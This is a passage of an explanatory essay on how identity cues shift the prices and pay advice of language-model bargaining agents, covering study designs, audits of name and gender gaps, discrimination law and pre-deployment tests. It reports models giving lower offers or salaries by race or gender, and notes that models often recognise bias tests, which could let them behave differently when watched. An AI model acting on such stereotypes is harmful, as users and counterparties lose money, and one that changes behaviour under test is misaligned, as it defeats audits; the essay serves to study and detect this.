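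which gives about 306 games per cell. With 34 cells, that makes about 10,400 games, compared with 4,320 in the revised version of *The Language of Bargaining*.

Those 306 games also have to come from about 31 different pairings. Four models give only 12 ordered pairings, and at a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of games from 12 pairings would give no more information than 12/0.3 = 40 independent games. Seven models would give 42 pairings, which is enough.

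Blocking the pairings, which means running every pairing in every condition and comparing it with itself, is much more efficient. The models differ so much that without blocking, their differences can hide the effect of a label. As English sellers, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were about 30 points apart, while the effect in question is 5.4 points. If the label had the same effect in every pairing, about 58 games per cell would be enough with blocking, because only the variance within pairings, 70% of the total, would still matter.

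The effect probably differs between pairings, and blocking would also show this. In the first version's Marwadi games, GPT-3.5 roughly broke even as a seller, with an advantage between −0.8 and 2.1, and that improvement alone accounts for nearly half of the 5.4-point gap. GPT-4o's advantage changed much less, from a range of 19.3–20.5 to one of 17.0–25.6. A conclusion about language models in general therefore still requires testing many models, however many games each plays.

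The true effect is probably smaller than 5.4, so even these numbers of games are probably too low. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many games, or about 330 independent games per cell. If the true gap is only 1.3, the rough estimate based on the revised Punjabi results, it takes about 1,430. Testing the contradicting fact also requires comparing two differences, which doubles the number of games per cell compared with a simple label effect of the same size. It would be sensible to run a small pilot to estimate the correlation within pairings before deciding which cells are worth running in full.

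Researchers should register their predictions before running the experiment. A design with 34 cells allows 561 comparisons between pairs of cells. At the 5% level, about 28 of them would look significant even if nothing had an effect, and it would be easy to find a cultural story for most of them afterwards. The registration should name a few main comparisons, such as trading communities against invented ones, and state which way the price should move under each explanation. It should also fix the prompts and the treatment of failed games. If sellers with the Marwari label then got less than sellers with an invented one, the result would count against the stereotype explanation, and nobody could reinterpret the low price as a sign of relational values.

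## Who gains and who loses when agents bargain by identity

When two agents bargain over a fixed sum, any change in the price moves money from one side to the other. Identity can affect the deal in three ways. An agent may act out a stereotype of its own user, or it may treat the other side according to a stereotype. It may also bargain differently in different languages, so that some users get worse deals even though the agent assumes nothing about who they are.

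### Three routes on one sale

Suppose again that a seller won't take less than 40, a buyer can pay up to 60, and the price is 47 when nobody's identity comes up. The other prices in this table are made up to show who pays in each case:

| What changes | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47 | 7 | 13 |
| The seller's agent assumes that its user puts relationships first | 45 | 5 | 15 |
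| The seller's agent assumes that a buyer with a Marwari surname is rich | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| The seller uses Hindi, and the agent concedes more in Hindi | 44 | 4 | 16 |

In the second row, the seller loses more than a quarter of his gain because of a preference he never expressed. In the third row, the buyer pays 3 more than someone with another surname who bargained in the same way. The last row involves no stereotype, so hiding the seller's identity from the agent wouldn't help him.

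A flattering stereotype can also harm the user. If an agent bargains harder because its user is a Marwari and sells at 52, the user gains 12 per sale instead of 7. But he may lose more from failed deals than he gains from higher prices, or he may have wanted a quick sale to a neighbour.

### Where agents already bargain

Companies were automating negotiations before ChatGPT existed. Walmart used a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers of goods Walmart doesn't resell, such as shopping carts. A 2022 article in *Harvard Business Review* reports that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers in a Canadian pilot. Stanford HAI reports that large companies are automating their supply-chain negotiations, and that in simulations, sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

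For individuals, getting advice from a model probably matters more so far than having one bargain for them. Nair and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that users in the United States alone send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay. A user can then use a number from such a conversation as an opening demand. Most of the evidence on identity and money concerns recommended numbers like these, which are weaker evidence than final prices.

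### What to offer a seller called Washington or Becker

The best-known evidence that models treat the other side by a stereotype comes from GPT-4. In *What's in a Name?* (2025), first released in 2024, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked what opening offer a buyer should make to a named seller. They used 40 names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women, and repeated each prompt 100 times per name. Some prompts named only the item, some described it, and some also gave an estimated value. These are the average recommended offers:

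| Item | Information in the prompt | Black-associated names | White-associated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Item only | $74 | $154 |
| Bicycle | Description | $338 | $342 |
| Bicycle | Description and value ($500) | $394 | $394 |
| Car | Item only | $16,410 | $18,718 |
| Car | Description | $8,175 | $8,199 |
| Car | Description and value ($15,000) | $12,315 | $12,461 |
| House | Item only | $351,640 | $348,488 |
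| House | Description | $275,710 | $302,528 |
| House | Description and value ($500,000) | $449,412 | $449,675 |

The user in these prompts is the buyer, so a low offer costs the seller money if the seller accepts it or bargains up from it. For the bicycle with no description, GPT-4 suggested offering $226 to white men and $61 to Black women. The gap was smaller with the newer GPT-4o, which suggested $181 for sellers with white-associated names and $150 for those with Black-associated names.

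Adding a description shrank the gap for the bicycle and the car but created one for the house. In some answers, GPT-4 wrote that it assumed the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. It had based a guess about the property on a guess about the seller, which a user who saw only one answer could mistake for ordinary valuation.

The estimated value, or numeric anchor, removed most of the disparities. The remaining gap for the car was $146, or about 1.2%, which was larger than chance would explain. Anchors didn't always help outside the purchase prompts. In a question about a city council election, GPT-4 gave Black and white candidates the same chance of winning until the prompt included how much money they had raised. It then gave white candidates a 52% chance and Black candidates a 45% chance. An anchor probably works best when it nearly determines the answer, as a car's market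 value does for a first offer.

Bargaining agents usually have price limits in their prompts, so the effect of a name on them may be closer to the car's $146 than to the bicycle's $80. But the agent still has to choose a price within those limits.

In an article in the journal *Mathematics*, Khaki and Choi studied whole negotiations in which GPT-4 Turbo played buyers and sellers who were white, Black, Asian or Latino men or women. Agents that knew the other side's race and gender made more profit than agents that didn't. This is close to the second route, but it doesn't show that any group lost more than another. Any extra sentence about the opponent might have the same effect, which a placebo prompt could check. Giving buyers an additional persona to improve their bargaining reduced the biases, possibly because agents with clearer instructions rely less on the other side's identity.

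### Pay advice and the user's own identity

A model that gives pay advice may stereotype its own user. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, had four models recommend an opening salary demand for jobs in Denver. The user's message included a sentence such as "I am a female" or "I am a migrant". Of 400 comparisons between two identities in the same field and at the same level of seniority, 111 showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The models often recommended substantially lower figures to women than to men, and mostly lower ones to refugees than to expatriates.

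The same team also gave models such identities before exam questions, and only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference in accuracy. A model can therefore seem unaffected by identity on a standard test and still give unequal advice about money.

Newer models also give unequal pay advice. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 80,000 queries to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The candidates differed only in first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Born and colleagues warn against relying on a single average because the models differ so much.

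The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. They gave more priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to stock options and relocation assistance for men. This pattern closely matched how strongly 500 American adults associated each item with the traditional role of caregiver or breadwinner. A woman who follows the advice may never ask for stock options, so comparing salaries alone would miss part of her loss. The experiment didn't test whether users follow such advice.

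An assistant can pick up a user's identity even if the user never writes a sentence like "I am a migrant". *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's statement that the most common single item in ChatGPT's memory is the user's name. The study put 900 names from 30 countries into prompts about food, clothes and traditions, and models often presumed a culture from the name, especially with Korean and Russian names. An assistant that remembers a surname might make similar assumptions when it negotiates the sale of the user's bicycle.

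### Different advice for different ways of writing

The third route can also operate within one language. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-5.2 and two small open models gave advice on pay, health and law when a user's race was signalled through a name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or African American English. The answers of OLMo 2, one of the small models, differed by 4% to 8% between the dialect and standard English, more than those of either other model. OLMo 2 never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, so it apparently responded to the wording itself.

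GPT-5.2 also recommended a salary about $254 lower for each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the prompt. Users who ask for the same advice in different styles can therefore get different recommendations, and the average recommendation may differ between groups whose members tend to write differently.

Nobody seems to have measured such losses in money for users of bargaining agents. The English and Korean negotiations by Eom and Khandwekar come closest, but none paired a Korean-speaking seller with an English-speaking buyer. Researchers could also test this route with the English and Hinglish questions from Nair and colleagues. Those questions also separate the first two routes, because some vary the identity of a freelancer setting a price and others vary the customer's.

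### Mixed and reversed results

Recent audits of hiring are more reassuring about race. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge job applications, loan applications and medical cases that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and Black applicants had a slight advantage in hiring scores. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports no overall difference in scores when the same résumés carried different Indian names, though particular combinations of model and job may still show one.

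*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found a small effect opposite to the usual one. In the hiring tests that showed a reliable difference, names typical of white men got the lowest scores. The effect was less than a third of the normal variation between repeated answers, and three of the four models tested came from one company.

Results for gender depend on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models mostly rated women as more qualified and more hireable than men, but assigned them lower pay. Developers may have trained models to avoid obvious discrimination in hiring without doing much about the pay they suggest. This explanation would fit the pay gaps that Born and colleagues found, but neither study tested it.

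The conclusion also depends on how the prompt conveys identity. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on three topics, and in eight of the nine combinations, at least two racial cues led to opposite conclusions about which group did better. All three models showed this reversal in pay advice. Names produced almost no racial difference, but GPT-5.2 inferred that a user was Black from at most 36% of the Black-associated names, compared with 99% of the explicit labels. A test that uses only names can therefore miss how a model responds when the prompt makes the user's race clear.

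On this evidence, racial gaps as large as GPT-4's are probably less common in current models when a name is the only cue, but gender gaps in pay advice persist. No published study appears to have repeated the purchase prompts on current models, so it is unclear whether they still make lower offers to sellers with Black-associated names.

### The case for adapting to a culture

An agent with no cultural instructions still has a bargaining style. It may ask the other side directly about its priorities, which Brett, Adair and their colleagues found to be more typical of American negotiators than Japanese ones. *Getting to Yes* (1981), probably the most influential American handbook on negotiation, recommends separating the people from the problem, which is hard to do when the relationship is much of what's at stake. Treating this style as neutral and others as deviations is also a cultural choice.

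Politeness can affect the deal as well as the user's comfort. Korean verb endings express deference, so an agent that uses a casual ending with an older supplier may offend him before it names a price. In Iran, a shopkeeper may at first refuse payment as a courtesy, a custom called taarof, and the customer is expected to insist on paying. An agent that took the refusal literally would wrongly conclude that the goods were free. A user in Seoul or Tehran has good reason to want an agent that knows these customs.

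But this kind of adaptation is about how to address people and interpret what they mean, and it doesn't require offering members of a group a different price.

An agent should change the price it bargains for when its user wants it to. Suppose a seller says he would rather take 45 from a neighbour than haggle up to 50. An agent that accepts 45 has then done what he wanted. But if the agent accepts 45 without being told this, because his surname suggests a collectivist culture, he loses 5 because of values he may not hold. Pawar and colleagues point out that people may have names from one culture and have grown up in another.

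Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is statistical discrimination, even when the average is accurate. This is their reply to the best defence of guessing, which is that the guess may be right on average. Women may value flexible hours more than men, for example, or one community may care more about lasting relationships. Born and colleagues add that preferences partly reflect past constraints. In research they cite, men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms moved closer together when the long-term cost in pay was made clear.

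An agent has to assume something about a user who says nothing, but it can assume the same thing about everyone, and it can ask, "Would you rather sell quickly or hold out for a higher price?" The user can answer in a few seconds and change the answer later. A user can't easily correct an assumption the agent makes from a surname, because the transcript may not show it. The employees in Project Deal, for instance, didn't notice when a weaker model got them worse deals.

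None of this justifies charging a buyer more because of a stereotype. He never asked the seller's agent to adapt to his community. The agent can still respond to what he does in the negotiation, for example by conceding less if he raises his offers quickly.

### What the law covers

The main US law on race and contracts is 42 U.S.C. 1981, which goes back to the Civil Rights Act of 1866. It gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". This right includes a contract's terms and conditions and applies to private businesses as well as the government. The Supreme Court has interpreted race to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics, so the law could probably cover a community like the Marwaris. It doesn't cover sex, which other laws deal with.

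A claimant under this rule must prove that the discrimination was intentional and that race made the difference to the outcome. Salinas and colleagues note that intent is hard to define for an algorithm, and they regard gaps between names mainly as evidence of disparate impact, where a practice affects groups differently without sound justification. American law prohibits disparate impact only in certain areas, such as employment, credit and housing, so a shop whose agent happens to charge buyers with some names more may be hard to sue. A shop that writes "Marwari buyers can afford more, so concede slowly" into the system prompt has left much clearer evidence of intent.

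The European Union's Directive 2000/43/EC goes further by requiring member states to prohibit discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in areas that include pay and the supply of goods and services available to the public. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of their racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

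Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. A large, repeatable gap in outcomes between names might be enough to shift the burden. The directive doesn't cover differences of treatment based on nationality. It doesn't list language as a protected ground either, but consistently worse terms in a minority's language could amount to indirect discrimination.

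### Checks before deployment

*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes how American housing enforcers have long sent out pairs of buyers with similar backgrounds who differ in a characteristic such as race. A deployer can run a more exact version of this test by scripting one side. The scripted buyer offers 44, then 47, then 50 in every run, and only the name, the stated community or the language changes. Apart from random variation, any difference in the agent's counter-offers must come from that change. The deployer should then vary the identity of the agent's own user in the same way.

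Language tests need a native speaker to check that the instructions and scripted messages are equally firm in both languages. Full negotiations between two agents should follow, because small effects can grow as each side reacts to the other. The results should include failed deals as well as prices.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users would give, rather than only swapping names, and reporting the results for each cue separately. Deleting names doesn't fully solve the problem. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that sociocultural details in anonymised résumés still produced differences between groups, and that 18 models ranked the groups in fairly similar orders.

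A deployer can also find a gap that isn't there. Suppose they try six names and compare the highest and lowest prices. Morla and colleagues show that even if names have no effect, this range will be about 2.25 times the typical difference between two runs with the same name, because six results usually span a wider range than two. The right comparison is with the range of six runs that all use the same name. If prices have a standard deviation of 4, detecting a gap of 1 between two groups of names takes about 250 independent runs per group.

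Vohra and Ravikiran found another kind of mistake in one of their own side tests, where Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower. The Black applicants' names had ended up on weaker applications, and the gap almost disappeared when they compared the same applications. A bargaining test therefore has to pair every name with the same goods and the same limits.

They also recommend planting a known disparity to see whether the test detects it. For example, a deployer could secretly instruct the agent to charge people with one group of names 2 more. If the test misses this, a result of "no difference" is weak evidence that the agent treats the groups equally.

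It shouldn't be obvious to a model that it is being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality. Realistic listings with varied goods and messages are therefore better than a series of identical requests, as long as each name appears equally often with each listing.

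Some problems are easier to prevent than to detect, and separating pricing from writing can prevent some of them. One part of the system can set the price from the item, a market estimate, the limits, the offers so far and the user's stated preferences. Another can write the message in the right language and with the right degree of politeness, without being able to change the price. The market estimate anchors the price, so any bias in its source will carry over. This design keeps names out of the pricing step, but a message that is more persuasive in one language than another can still affect what the other side accepts.

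The checks need repeating whenever the model changes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that, with the same prompts in simulated procurement negotiations, more capable models secured more of the possible gains and agreed to fewer contracts that left them worse off. A new model may also respond to names differently, even if it bargains better overall.
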